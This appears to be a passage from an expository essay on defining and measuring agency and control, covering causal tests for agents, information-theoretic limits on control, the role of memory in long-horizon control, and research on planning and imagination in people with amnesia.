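Under certain assumptions, Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly identifies every decision and every goal in a system. The assumptions are demanding:

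- Agents always make the best choice for their goals, whatever the experimenters change, and choose between equally good options in a fixed order.
- The experimenters can make any variable depend on its causes in any way they like.
- The agents know about each change before they settle on a policy.
- Each agent's decisions and goals are connected to one another, and separate from those of other agents.

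The procedure can fail when the last assumption is false. If a person and a robot share a goal, it counts them as a single agent. It can also miss an agent whose decision affects another agent's reward but not its own.

Agents have to know about the changes, which is a serious practical difficulty. Someone who does not know that her heater now cools the room will turn it on when she is cold, just as the thermostat would. A researcher therefore has to be sure that a system had the chance to learn before concluding that it cannot adapt. Telling people is usually enough, but animals and trained programs may need many trials, so the method is most practical in simulations, where trials are easy to run.

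Another limitation of the test is that it can identify an agent but doesn't measure how much control the agent has. A prisoner with a broken door handle passes the test if she would open her cell door with a working one, even though she has no control over the door. Measuring an agent's control requires something like empowerment.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* treats a similar idea, which it calls functional agency, as a matter of degree. The degree depends on how sophisticated a system's way of choosing actions is, how well it models outcomes, and how well it adapts. The simplest model of outcomes contains only correlations, such as the one between wet streets and umbrellas. A better model predicts the effects of actions, and the best also covers what would have happened if the system had acted differently. Functional agency requires freedom in how to reach a goal but not in choosing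 the goal.

### Six hard cases

The table below applies these accounts to six systems. Most of the verdicts follow from the accounts' definitions rather than from their proponents' statements about those systems.

| System | Optimisation power | Flint's definition | Empowerment | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid heading for Earth | High if its goal is to hit Earth, but physics predicts the impact without a goal | No | 0 bits | No |
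| Ball in a bowl | Several bits if its goal is the bottom, but gravity explains this | Yes, weakly | 0 bits | No |
| Thermostat | Several bits, depending on the baseline | Yes, with the heater and room | Up to 1 bit over one step | Only with its designers |
| Bacterium swimming away from a poison | Several bits, depending on the baseline | Yes, with its surroundings | Above 0 | Only with evolution, if it cannot learn |
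| Black hole | High if its goal is to swallow matter, but gravity explains this | Depends on how one counts states | 0 bits | No |
| Will that binds heirs | Above 0 if the heirs would otherwise have acted differently | Yes, with the heirs and courts | 0 bits for the document | Only with its writer |

The asteroid does not steer towards anything. It is like Flint's example of a satellite, which does not return to its old orbit after a push. The ball in a bowl steers in Flint's sense, but it has no alternatives and would not roll differently if rolling had different consequences.

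A black hole is not an optimising system if one counts microscopic arrangements, even though, like a more powerful version of the bowl, it draws matter from a wide region into a small one and no push will get it out. Physicists assign black holes an enormous entropy, which means that far more arrangements correspond to the hole than to the matter that formed it. The target is therefore larger than the set of starting states. Flint excludes the universe as a whole for the same reason, since almost all of its possible states are the disordered ones it is heading for.

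The bacterium can be judged in much the same way as the thermostat. If the poison became nutritious, a bacterium with a fixed, inherited response would still swim away from it. Natural selection might change that response over many generations, much as designers might change how a thermostat works. People who feel that the bacterium is much more of an agent may be thinking of how it keeps itself alive, while the thermostat serves someone else's purpose, which may be an important difference but is not a difference in control.

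The will is the only one of the six whose effects are both long-lasting and deliberate. Suppose a woman leaves her house to her nephew on condition that he never sells it. If he tries to, a court stops him, so the document, the courts and the heir together keep returning to the target. If three nephews in four would otherwise have sold the house within 20 years, his still having it then counts as 2 bits of control. But the document would stay the same if courts began to read such conditions differently, whereas the woman would have chosen other words if she had known they would. The agency was therefore hers when she wrote the will, and the control lasts for decades after her death because an agent does not have to exist when the effects it controls occur.

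Optimisation power is useful for comparing systems already known to have goals, but not for finding agents, because it is easy to invent a goal on which a system scores highly. Flint's definition applies to steering whether or not there is an agent. Checking for alternatives and for adaptation to consequences comes closer to finding agents, although both methods depend on where one draws the system's boundary.

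### Whether the answer depends on a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues argue that every measurement of agency presupposes four choices. These correspond to four criteria for agency: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adapts its actions to them. The criteria are based largely on 2009 work by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde.

Abel and colleagues illustrate the choice of boundary with Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick, which could count as part of the person or part of her surroundings. Likewise, the boundary of a learning program could include its whole neural network or only the last few layers, and the choice can change which policy is best. Someone who thinks agency is objective can reply that two boundaries pick out two different systems, which may differ in agency. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply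 and say that their argument does not depend on the boundary alone.

A system is the source of its actions only if it does more than react to a push, as a wall does when a wrecking ball knocks it down. Identifying the source requires a causal model, and Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on which variables the model includes. If a researcher includes the mouse's position but leaves out its choice, the position may look like the decision. A defender can reply that adding the missing variable would correct this mistake.

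Many learning programs contain an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which predicts how well each action will turn out. Kenton and colleagues find two agents in a detailed model of such a program and one agent in a coarser model, and consider both models accurate. The number of agents therefore depends on the model's level of detail. But in both models the program influences its surroundings to obtain reward, so it has control in either case.

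Abel and colleagues point out that one could say a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. This problem has a mathematical version. A system that values all outcomes equally has no reason to prefer any action, so whatever it does is consistent with its having no goal. Observation alone can therefore never establish what a system wants, but the experiments with the mouse rule out many goals that would otherwise fit. Empowerment avoids the problem because it does not refer to goals, although someone still has to choose which outcomes to distinguish.

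The argument about adaptivity goes back to the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. A thermostat is adaptive if any change in its output counts, but not if its rule has to change. A defender can accept this and specify which changes count, as Kenton and colleagues do by requiring the rule to change when the consequences of actions change.

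These premises do not show that every verdict depends on a frame. On the source of action, Abel and colleagues claim only that some cases have two plausible models with different verdicts. On adaptivity, they claim this for many systems, but not all. Their criteria require an agent to meet all four conditions, so a system that fails at least one condition in every plausible frame is not an agent in any plausible frame. Deciding which frames are plausible requires another choice, but they suggest choosing frames by how well they help people predict and explain, so that choice is not arbitrary. They also say that they have not yet precisely defined a frame or given a formal proof.

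### Agency as something people attribute

*Agents without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) makes a more radical objection, that agency is a status people give one another, and sometimes machines, when they hold them accountable, and not a property of an individual system at all. It quotes the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". On this view, it makes no sense to say that AI systems are gaining agency, though more people may be treating them as agents.

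Timaite and Castelle use a framework from the anthropologists Enfield and Kockelman, in which agency has two sides. *Flexibility* means controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. *Accountability* means that others praise or blame the behaviour, and that the agent has rights and duties. Timaite and Castelle apply this framework to six definitions of agents from 1990s AI research. All six include control and design, but only one includes anticipation or any form of accountability.

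They also raise a political concern that companies may be able to shift the blame for harm to their products if the public comes to believe that AI systems are agents. To show how far current systems are from being accountable, they ask whether a user would expect an AI agent to return a gift.

This is a good reason to be careful about using the word "agent" in law, but it does not follow that control is a matter of attribution. A thermostat heats a room whether or not anyone holds it accountable. If a program orders a thousand chairs, they arrive whether or not anyone blames the program, its owner or its developer. Even if accountability is social, we can still ask how far the future depends on what a system does.

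Sometimes, however, attribution is itself a source of control. The will binds the nephew only because courts and relatives treat the dead woman's wishes as binding. Measuring control in such cases requires including other people's attitudes in the surroundings, just as measuring a thermostat's control requires including the heater.

### A profile instead of a single scale

Timaite and Castelle also criticise an account that gives agency several dimensions, because it still treats agency as something an individual has. The same criticism would apply to Dung's account in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, but that account suggests a reply. Dung sets aside research on when people call machines agents, arguing that superficial features such as appearance strongly influence these judgements. In his minimal sense, a system has a goal if ascribing one helps to predict, understand or control its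 behaviour, but the patterns that make this possible are objective.

He describes a system's agency by its position on five dimensions:

- *Goal-directedness*: at the minimum, the system seeks out certain states and maintains them despite disturbances. At a higher level, it works out which actions lead to which outcomes and how valuable those outcomes are, instead of relying on habit.
- *Autonomy*: it starts acting without a prompt and relies on what it has learned more than on what its designers built in.
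- *Efficacy*: it affects the world without needing someone else to act for it.
- *Planning*: it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts far ahead.
- *Intentionality*: it acts for reasons, which on Dung's account takes beliefs and probably the ability to reflect on its reasons.

Researchers can test for some of these directly. For example, they can distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit in an animal by making a food unappealing and seeing whether the animal stops working for it.

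According to Dung, one system has more agency than another overall only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Often neither system meets this condition. A bacterium has some efficacy because it moves by itself, while a person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with her eyes, has very little. But she scores far higher than the bacterium on planning and intentionality. Neither is more of an agent overall, although they can be compared on each dimension. Goal-directedness is the only dimension that all the others require, so a robot that chooses its movements at random is not an agent, however much it changes its surroundings.

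Dung's profile helps explain why systems can be agents in one respect and not in another, but it has no units and does not specify how much of the future a system determines. Efficacy and planning matter most for that. A language model that only produces text has no efficacy on Dung's account, but it gains some when software turns its output into actions. Planning is harder to add. Dung's example is a chatbot that cannot carry what it learns in one conversation over to the next, which severely limits how far ahead it can plan.

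## Why control over distant outcomes depends on retained information

Suppose a switch has two positions, up and down, and has a 10% chance of flipping by itself at each of ten steps. An agent sets the switch at the start, choosing up and down equally often, and can set it again before every later step. How much the first choice affects the final position depends on whether the agent remembers that choice.

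An agent that sees only the current position cannot tell whether the switch has flipped. If the switch is up, the agent may have chosen up, or it may have chosen down and the switch has flipped since. It can do no better than leave the switch alone, so the switch ends in the chosen position only if it flips an even number of times. The chance that the switch is in the chosen position minus the chance that it is not starts at 1. Each step multiplies this difference by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which leaves 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107 after ten steps. The chance of ending in the chosen position is (1 + 0.107)/2 ≈ 0.554. This corresponds to an entropy of 0.992 bits, so the first choice gives only about 0.008 bits of information about the final position, the same as in a chain of ten unreliable lamp switches.

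An agent that remembers one bit, the position it chose, can reset the switch before each step. Then only a flip at the last step, which happens 10% of the time, can change the result. The first choice therefore carries 0.53 bits, the same as a single press of the lamp's switch. It would still carry 0.53 bits after a hundred steps, whereas without memory it would carry less than a billionth of a bit. But the memory must be more reliable than the switch. If the stored bit also has a 1% chance of flipping at each of the nine steps before the last reset, the first choice carries only 0.35 bits.

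An agent that always sets a switch to up needs no memory of a choice, because its target is part of its rule, like the temperature of a thermostat fixed at 20 degrees. Retained information is anything stored about the past, the goal or a commitment that can still affect later action, so a built-in target counts. The agent needs a separate memory only if it chooses its target after it is built.

### What a bit of information is worth

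An agent can reset the switch without knowing its current position, because "set to up" works from either position. If the only control were a button that reverses the switch, the agent would need to know the current position as well as the desired one.

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a general limit on how much such knowledge can help:

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

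X is the system's state before the controller acts, and C is the controller's own state, which determines its action. ΔH_closed is how much the controller reduces the entropy of the system's state when it uses what it has observed, and ΔH_open is the largest reduction it could achieve with the same actions without observing anything. I(X;C) is the information the controller has gathered about X. Each bit of this information therefore lets the controller remove at most one additional bit of uncertainty. Only an agent with some plasticity, as Abel and colleagues define it, can benefit from the I(X;C) term.

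If the switch is equally likely to be up or down, pressing the button blindly leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so ΔH_open is zero. A controller that sees the position can always bring the switch to up, which removes the whole bit. If it misreads the position 10% of the time, it gathers 0.53 bits of information and removes 0.53 bits of uncertainty. With the original lever, ΔH_open is already 1 bit and observing adds nothing, because an action that leads from many states to one requires no information about the present state. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a later paper by Touchette and Lloyd, gives a hand brake as an example of such an action.

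The inequality covers a single action, as *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) also states, and requires both kinds of control to have the same actions available. ΔH_open must be the maximum over every possible starting distribution, not just the actual one, because an observation narrows the possible states and an action may work better on the narrower set. For a series of actions, Touchette and Lloyd make every term conditional on what the controller has already done, so only new information counts. *Thermodynamics of feedback controlled systems* (2008) reaches the same result for repeated control.

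A controller can fall short of the limit by using its information badly. Suppose it measures how far an object is from its target, and the measurement error varies as much as the distance itself, so the measurement provides half a bit of information. Moving the object by the full measured distance leaves its position as uncertain as before, while moving it by half that distance reduces the uncertainty by half a bit, the most the limit allows. Low entropy also does not guarantee success, since a switch that is certain to be in the wrong position has zero entropy. Touchette and Lloyd treat reducing entropy as necessary for control but not sufficient.

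Some systems keep producing new uncertainty, so a controller must keep gathering information to hold them still. Touchette and Lloyd simulated a number x that changes at each step according to x → r·x(1 − x). With r at about 3.78, small differences in x grow by a factor of 1.5 per step on average, which adds 0.59 bits of uncertainty. A controller that makes small adjustments to r must therefore gather at least 0.59 bits per step. They switched on such a controller at step 50, and it held x close to its target. When they switched it off at step 150, the instability returned immediately.

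An older limit is the law of requisite variety, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby set out in the 1950s. A regulator can reduce the variety of outcomes only as far as the variety of its own responses allows. With eight disturbances and two responses, there must be at least four outcomes, provided no single response turns different disturbances into the same outcome. If the disturbances are equally likely, the outcomes have at least 3 − 1 = 2 bits of entropy. Ashby's proviso corresponds to a ΔH_open of zero. His limit then follows from Touchette and Lloyd's, because a controller's information about the system cannot exceed the entropy of its own state. Theirs is stricter because a controller can have varied responses without information about the system. For example, a blindfolded person with eight buttons has 3 bits of variety but no information.

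None of these results specifies when the controller must gather its information. A thermostat needs no memory because it acts on the temperature as soon as it reads it. A controller needs memory when time passes between an observation and the action that depends on it.

### When the present observation is not enough

An agent partially observes its environment if what it sees at one moment does not reveal the whole state. Its best action may then depend on its entire history of observations and actions. It can store a *belief state*, the probability of each possible state given that history, instead of the history itself.

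Suppose the switch is hidden behind a panel, flips 10% of the time at each step, and has an indicator that is right 80% of the time. The agent starts with no idea of the position, and the indicator shows "up", so the probability that the switch is up is 80%. One step later the switch may have flipped, so the probability falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. A second "up" reading would then raise it to 92%, while a "down" reading would lower it to 42%. Even after a thousand readings, the agent needs only the current probability, because the best action is the same for any two histories that lead to the same probability.

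A belief state is sufficient for acting well, but this does not show that it is necessary. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about what is necessary. Suppose two environments look identical at some point but require different actions there. An agent with the same memory in both will choose its action in the same way, so it will often be wrong in at least one. Any agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must therefore have different memories at that point. It need not calculate probabilities, as long as its memory distinguishes the two environments.

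The theorem requires the agent to be closer to optimal when the decision comes later. It applies if the agent's loss, compared with the best possible policy, is less than ½ργᵀg. Here ρ is the lowest probability with which a good policy reaches the decision point, T is the latest step at which it does so, g is the cost of a wrong action there, and γ is the discount factor for each step of delay. If ρ and g are 1 and γ is 0.99, the limit is 0.45 for a decision at step 10 but only 0.003 for a decision at step 500. An agent that gives little weight to the distant future can therefore forget information it will need then and still count as nearly optimal.

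Yamin and colleagues tested this in a small simulated world where a corridor forks into an upper and a lower arm. The agent knows which arm to reach, but in one version of the world the "up" and "down" controls are swapped, and the agent can find this out only by trying one of them.

| Agent | Success rate over eight training runs |
|---|---|
| No memory | 19% |
| Last few states and actions | 88% |
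| Recurrent network, remembers states | 75% |
| Recurrent network, remembers states and actions | 78% |
| No memory, but told whether the controls are swapped | 100% |
| Recurrent network, told whether the controls are swapped | 78% |

The memoryless agent's 19% success rate makes lacking memory look more harmful than it is, since an agent that guessed at the fork would succeed half the time. The memoryless agent did worse because its training pushed it toward both branches, and it often hesitated at the fork until time ran out. A recurrent network that already had the answer succeeded 78% of the time, which suggests that the other recurrent networks fell short because they were hard to train, not because they lacked information.

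Yamin and colleagues tested for retained information more directly by training a simple classifier to tell, from an agent's internal state at the fork, whether the controls were swapped. On the first visit, the classifier did no better than chance for any of the four agents that had not been told, because they had not yet tried either control. On later visits, it was right 97% to 100% of the time for the agents with memory and 50% for the agent without.

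### Knowing how the world responds

The agents at the fork had to find out which of two worlds they were in. An agent that pursues many goals must also know how its world responds to actions. In 1970, Conant and Ashby claimed in their "good regulator theorem" that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the 1970 proof shows only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that minimises entropy chooses its actions without randomness. A device that always does the same thing also acts without randomness, but it would be odd to call it a model of anything.

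Richens and colleagues prove a more substantial result. They consider agents that receive goals made up of several subgoals, such as "reach this state, then that one". Suppose that for every goal with up to n subgoals, an agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can work out the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

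√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose a tester wants to know how often the switch flips. She gives the agent a goal it can achieve either by pressing a red button first and then seeing the switch flip at most k times in 50 steps, or by pressing a green button first and then seeing it flip more than k times. A competent agent presses the button for the more likely result. If it presses green when k is 4 and red when k is 5, it is acting as if the switch flips about 5 times in 50. If δ is 10% and the true flip rate is also 10%, the formula gives an error of at most 14 percentage points for agents that can handle 11 subgoals, and 4.5 points for those that can handle 101. An agent therefore needs more accurate knowledge to be competent over longer sequences of subgoals.

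The proof assumes that the world has finitely many states and fixed probabilities, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the agent sees the whole state and does not randomise. The theorem requires the agent to be competent at every goal, although the proof uses only n of them. Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Although the agents failed completely at some goals, a simplified version of the procedure recovered the world's probabilities with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, provided that δ is below one half, and to agents that see only part of the state.

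Agents whose goals concern only the next step are an exception. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for every such goal but whose choices carry no information about the world's probabilities. For agents with longer goals, the theorem establishes that their policies contain the information in a world model, but not that they use a model when they plan. This information may also have been fixed before the task began, so it does not replace a memory of what has happened since.

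### Goals, situations and commitments

During a long task, an agent has to retain information about its goal, the state of the world, and the commitments it has made. It can lose any one of these while keeping the other two, and the result depends on which one it loses.

An agent that loses its goal can still see and act competently. The agent that forgot which position it had chosen could still see and move the switch, but it had no reason to prefer one position to the other. Similarly, a program running a shop might track its stock and honour its contracts, but start maximising sales when its owner had asked for profit. Looking around the shop more carefully would not help, because the program can rarely work out what the owner wants from what it finds there.

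If the agent instead loses track of the state of the world, it still pursues the right goal but acts on mistaken beliefs about the current situation. The shop orders a hundred chairs although a hundred are already on their way. This kind of loss is often the easiest to repair, since the agent can count the stock or ask the supplier. It is serious when the evidence was available only once, or when the agent does not realise it has forgotten something.

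Commitments are harder to recognise as a separate kind of retained information because they are, in a sense, part of the state of the world. They are distinct because they restrict the agent's later choices on account of an earlier one. If a shop promises its last ten chairs to one customer and then forgets, selling them to another looks like a good decision, because the shop still has its goal and a correct stock count, and neither records the promise.

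Commitments matter even if nobody else relies on them. Suppose an agent knows its goal and two equally good ten-step plans for reaching it, but a mixture of the two fails. If the agent forgets which plan it is following and cannot tell from its surroundings, it has to pick one at random at each step. Its chance of following the same plan throughout is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 512, even though it lacks only the one bit that records its decision.

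The agent can store any of this information outside itself, for example in a notebook, as long as the information survives and reaches the agent when it has to act.

### Time capsules, stones and dams

Some actions shape the distant future even if the agent forgets them. Someone who buries a letter in a steel box can forget it the next day and still determine what a stranger reads a century later, and a dam can hold back a river long after its builders have died.

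Control over distant outcomes does not always require an agent to remember. The buried letter is a counterexample, because it affects what happens later without affecting anything the writer does later, so it is not retained information in the sense that matters here. In another sense, the box, the stone's momentum and the dam's concrete are all forms of memory. If an action affects a later state, something must carry its influence through every moment in between. In information theory, this means the world at a later time cannot contain more information about an action than the whole world, including the agent, contained at any time between the two. But this holds for every cause and effect, so a claim about agents that relied on it would be trivial.

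The capsule works because almost nothing disturbs it. Similarly, if the switch had only a 0.01% chance of flipping at each step, an agent without memory would still have 0.99 bits of influence on the switch's position after ten steps. Memory is valuable to the extent that disturbances would otherwise erase an agent's influence and the agent can correct them. For example, if the capsule's site floods, someone has to remember where the capsule is in order to rescue it.

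Someone throwing a stone needs information too, but only before letting go. She must know where the target is and roughly how stones fly. Once she lets go, nothing she learns can change the stone's path, so she misses if the target moves. This is acceptable for a two-second flight because the target has little time to move, but most targets will move over two years.

The dam is the best of the three counterexamples because it continues to counteract disturbances, keeping the valley below dry whether the river is high or low. It doesn't need to observe anything because, like the hand brake, it turns many starting states into the same outcome. Its builders chose its height using what they knew about the river, and the concrete preserves the result without their having to recall that knowledge. But the dam holds back only the floods they allowed for. If the climate changes or the valley's inhabitants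 decide they want a lake, someone has to observe this and alter the dam.

An agent can control a distant outcome without remembering anything if the effects of its action last by themselves, or if it can build something that handles the disturbances it foresees. It needs retained information if it has to correct disturbances it could not foresee, or if its later actions must fit what happened earlier. Most long projects, such as running a shop for a year, involve both of these needs, so control over distant outcomes usually depends on memory.

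### Information that keeps a system in existence

An agent can retain a lot of information that does not affect what it achieves. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) proposes a way to separate useful information from the rest without assigning the system a goal from outside. It defines *semantic information* as the information a system has about its environment that it needs to continue existing.

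To measure semantic information, one scrambles the correlations between a system and its surroundings and checks how much less likely the system is to survive for a chosen time. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure survival by how far the system stays in a state of low entropy. Moving rocks to different fields hardly affects whether they turn to dust within a year, and moving hurricanes to other stretches of warm ocean makes little difference to them an hour later. But a bird that has hidden food for the winter may starve if it is moved to a different forest, because its memory of the hiding places would be useless there. The amount of semantic information is the least information that could be left unscrambled without reducing the system's chances of survival. If a bird had 4 bits about its food and 3 bits about something irrelevant to its survival, only the 4 bits would count.

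The information that matters most over a long horizon can look useless over a short one. The bird's memory of its hiding places, for example, may not help it in the next hour, but its life may depend on that memory over a year.

But agents use information for much besides staying alive. A mother who runs into a burning house to fetch her child uses her memory of which room he sleeps in to control the future, at the risk of her own life. This measure gives that information a negative value, just as it does for a mutant bacterium that detects food and swims away from it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert allow researchers to choose a different measure of how well a system is doing, such as one that includes the child's survival. But the researcher is then deciding what the system's goal is, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert had set out to avoid.

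The biologist Michael Levin describes an agent's *cognitive light cone* as the region of space and time that its largest goals cover. The term comes from physics, where a light cone contains all the events that a signal from a given point could reach. A bacterium's cone extends to nearby food over the next few moments. A dog's may include its neighbourhood and the next few days, and a person's can include the whole planet long after her death. The idea can be used to compare very different agents on one scale. It also gives memory a clear role, since an agent can hardly work towards a goal for next year if it cannot remember the goal.

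However, the reach of an agent's goals can differ greatly from the reach of its control. Someone may want world peace in a thousand years and have no effect on it, and a careless camper may burn down a forest that would have stood for centuries. The woman with severe amnesia may still care deeply about how her grandchildren's lives turn out, so her cognitive light cone would extend over decades, far beyond her control.

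## Memory, planning and memory loss in people

A woman who decides on Monday to give a dinner party on Saturday may do nothing about it that day, but the decision affects the rest of her week. She turns down a concert, buys wine on Wednesday and borrows chairs from a neighbour. People control much of their future by deciding early and acting later, which works only if some trace of the decision lasts until it is time to act.

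### Intentions as retained commitments

The philosopher Michael Bratman set out a theory of such decisions in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He thought that intending to do something involves a commitment, which is missing from the simpler account of intention as wanting to do something and believing that one will. Someone can want to give a party, and expect to give one, while still wondering whether she should. She intends to give it only once she has settled that question.

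Once she has decided, she stops comparing the party with the concert and doesn't seriously consider anything else that would take up Saturday evening. She works on the problems the decision created, such as whom to invite and what to cook. Her plan can stay incomplete for days, because she can choose a dessert on Friday, when she knows what the market has. She makes each of these later decisions on the assumption that the party will happen.

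This extends her control over time because many outcomes require steps that are useful only together. Wine, chairs and invitations are little use without a party, so if she reconsidered the party every morning, she would be like the agent that forgot which of two equally good plans it was following. Deciding early also lets her think while she has time, rather than at six o'clock on Saturday when the shops are shut. Other people can also plan around her decision, as her guests do when they hire babysitters.

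An intention can outlast the reasons for it. If most of the guests fall ill, going ahead would be foolish. Bratman argues that people therefore need good habits about when to reconsider, and that sticking to a plan without rethinking it can be reasonable if the habit that leads them to do so generally serves them well.

According to planning theory, a person who decides on Monday to give a party must still know on Thursday that she is giving one, but she doesn't have to remember deciding. She may have forgotten where she was on Monday and even why a party seemed a good idea.

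### Kinds of memory

Psychologists distinguish episodic memory from semantic memory. *Episodic memory* is memory of events a person has lived through, such as making a decision in the kitchen on Monday. Endel Tulving, who introduced the term in 1972, compared it to travelling back in time. *Semantic memory* is knowledge of facts, including facts about oneself, without any recollection of learning them. For example, most people know where they were born but don't remember being born.

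*Prospective memory* is remembering to do something at the right moment, whether the cue is a time ("at four o'clock") or an event ("when I pass the shop"). It can fail even if the person still knows what she intended. Suppose she plans to buy wine on Wednesday but walks past the wine shop without stopping. If she could have stated her plan when asked, her semantic memory of it was intact, but her prospective memory failed.

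Damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep inside each side of the brain, often causes amnesia. People with *anterograde* amnesia cannot form new lasting memories, people with *retrograde* amnesia have lost old ones, and many people have both. Researchers have studied these cases to find out whether people who lose memories of their past also lose the ability to imagine or plan their future.

### Imagining the future without episodic memory

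The best-known case is K.C., who suffered extensive brain damage in a motorcycle accident in 1981 and could no longer remember any event from his own life. *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time* (Craver, Kwan and colleagues, 2014) reproduces a conversation in which Tulving asked him what he would be doing the next day. K.C. was silent for fifteen seconds, then said he didn't know. He could still repeat the question, so he had not lost track of it. He described his state of mind as "blank" and compared trying to answer to being told to find a chair in an empty room.

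Another patient, H.M., could form no new episodic memories after surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes to treat epilepsy. Mullally and Maguire (2014) report in *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* that when someone asked him in 1992 what he would do tomorrow, he answered "whatever is beneficial". They point out that K.C.'s brain damage was too widespread to show which region was responsible. Conversations with two men also can't establish how common the problem is.

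Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007) made the first systematic test in *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*. They asked five men with amnesia and damage to both hippocampi to imagine ten scenes and describe each in as much detail as they could. Ten healthy men of similar age, education and verbal IQ did the same. Seven scenes were everyday settings such as a beach, a pub or a museum. The other three were possible events in the person's own future: something at Christmas, something next weekend and a meeting with a friend. The researchers scored each description for richness from 0 to 60, using the details it contained, the speaker's own ratings and a judgement of overall quality.

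The patients averaged 27.5 and the healthy men 45.1. The patients' scenes also tended to be fragmented, without a clear spatial layout. Forgetting the task does not explain the gap, since a card on the desk reminded them of the scene and they did not repeat themselves. A lack of raw material does not seem to explain it either, since one patient did no better when the researchers gave him relevant photographs, sounds and smells.

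The main scorer knew which participants were patients, but a second scorer who did not know gave similar scores to the two people whose descriptions were checked. A more important limit is that the patients did as badly when imagining a beach as when imagining next weekend. Hassabis and his team therefore found a difficulty in constructing scenes of any kind, including future ones. They did not test planning, and a person can plan an event without being able to picture it.

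Not all patients have this difficulty. In *Role of the hippocampus in remembering the past and imagining the future*, Squire, van der Horst and colleagues (2010) tested five people with damage to both hippocampi and one with larger lesions around them. They asked each person to recount events from the distant and recent past and imagine plausible events in the near future. *Sparing of spatial mental imagery in patients with hippocampal lesions* lists this study among those in which patients gave a normal amount of detail about imagined experiences.

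Part of the disagreement may be about who counts as amnesic. Mullally and Maguire object that the patients with intact imagining in one study had only mild memory problems, which did not differ significantly from those of the healthy group. That objection does not apply to P01, one of the five men Hassabis and colleagues tested, who had severe amnesia but imagined scenes as well as his healthy counterparts did. In *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010) looked for a similar patient and found Jon, who has had amnesia since childhood and can also imagine future scenes. Both men had lost about half the volume of their hippocampi, and brain scans showed activity in the remaining tissue.

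Remembering and imagining may both rely on the ability to construct a scene, which Mullally and Maguire attribute to the hippocampus. This explains the cases of P01 and Jon better than the view that people imagine the future only by drawing on remembered events. Damage to the hippocampus will often impair both abilities, but someone with enough working tissue may keep one without the other. People who have had amnesia since childhood may also piece scenes together from general knowledge, with some effort.

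### Caring about a future one cannot picture

Someone who cannot imagine next week might be expected to live for the present. Psychologists can test this by offering a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. Most people show *temporal discounting*: they will take somewhat less to avoid a wait, and the longer the wait, the less they will accept. K.C. should have discounted later rewards very steeply if he cared only about the present, and should always have chosen the larger sum if the delay made no difference to him.

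In *Future decision-making without episodic mental time travel*, Kwan, Craver and colleagues (2011) found that K.C., who had amnesia, made choices well within the range of healthy people's, with rewards of $100 and $2,000 and delays of up to ten years. He did so even though he could not imagine what he would do with the money or explain why he preferred to wait. Three other people with amnesia, D.G., D.A. and H.C., also chose normally. So did S.G., the subject of *Episodic future thinking and future-based decision-making in a case of retrograde amnesia*, who had lost memories of their personal past and had a severely impaired ability to imagine the future, but could still form new memories fairly well.

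K.C. also understood time. He told the researchers that nobody can change the past but that people can change the future "by doing different things". On a questionnaire about attitudes to time, he scored lower than 99% of people on living for present pleasure and high on orientation towards the future. These questions tested knowledge and attitudes that he could have had since before the accident.

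People usually discount future losses less than future gains. One explanation is that they dread waiting for a loss, which would seem to require imagining the wait. Patt, Strang and Verfaellie (2024) tested this in *The sign effect in temporal discounting does not require the hippocampus*, with six amnesic people and fourteen healthy ones. Participants chose between losing some amount now, up to $150, and losing $100 after a delay of between one day and five years, so they could accept a larger loss to avoid the wait. Both groups discounted losses less than gains, and the difference was about the same size in each. Patt and colleagues suggest that people can take dread into account by drawing on general knowledge about themselves. For example, someone can know that she hates waiting for bad news without picturing herself waiting.

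The study had so few patients that it could reliably detect only a very large difference between the groups, about 1.26 standard deviations, so it could have missed a moderate loss of concern about the future. Still, several laboratories have found similar results, which makes it unlikely that amnesia generally abolishes this concern.

Researchers have also tried reminding people of a coming personal event, such as a granddaughter's birthday, before they choose. Kwan, Craver and colleagues used this method in *Cueing the personal future to reduce discounting in intertemporal choice* to test whether the ability to imagine the event matters. Laboratories have reported different results on whether amnesic people respond to such reminders as healthy people do.

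All these choices test how much people value the future, and they require very little memory. The person sees both options, decides within seconds, and doesn't have to remember a year later that somebody owes her $100. People with amnesia do worse when good choices depend on what happened earlier. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw cards from several decks and must learn which ones pay off in the long run. Rosenbaum, Kwan and colleagues, in *No evidence of risk-taking or impulsive behaviour*, cite findings that people with hippocampal damage form no clear preference for the better decks, even over many rounds. They may want to win as much as anyone else, but they have trouble learning which decks are better.

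### Plans with a built-in reminder

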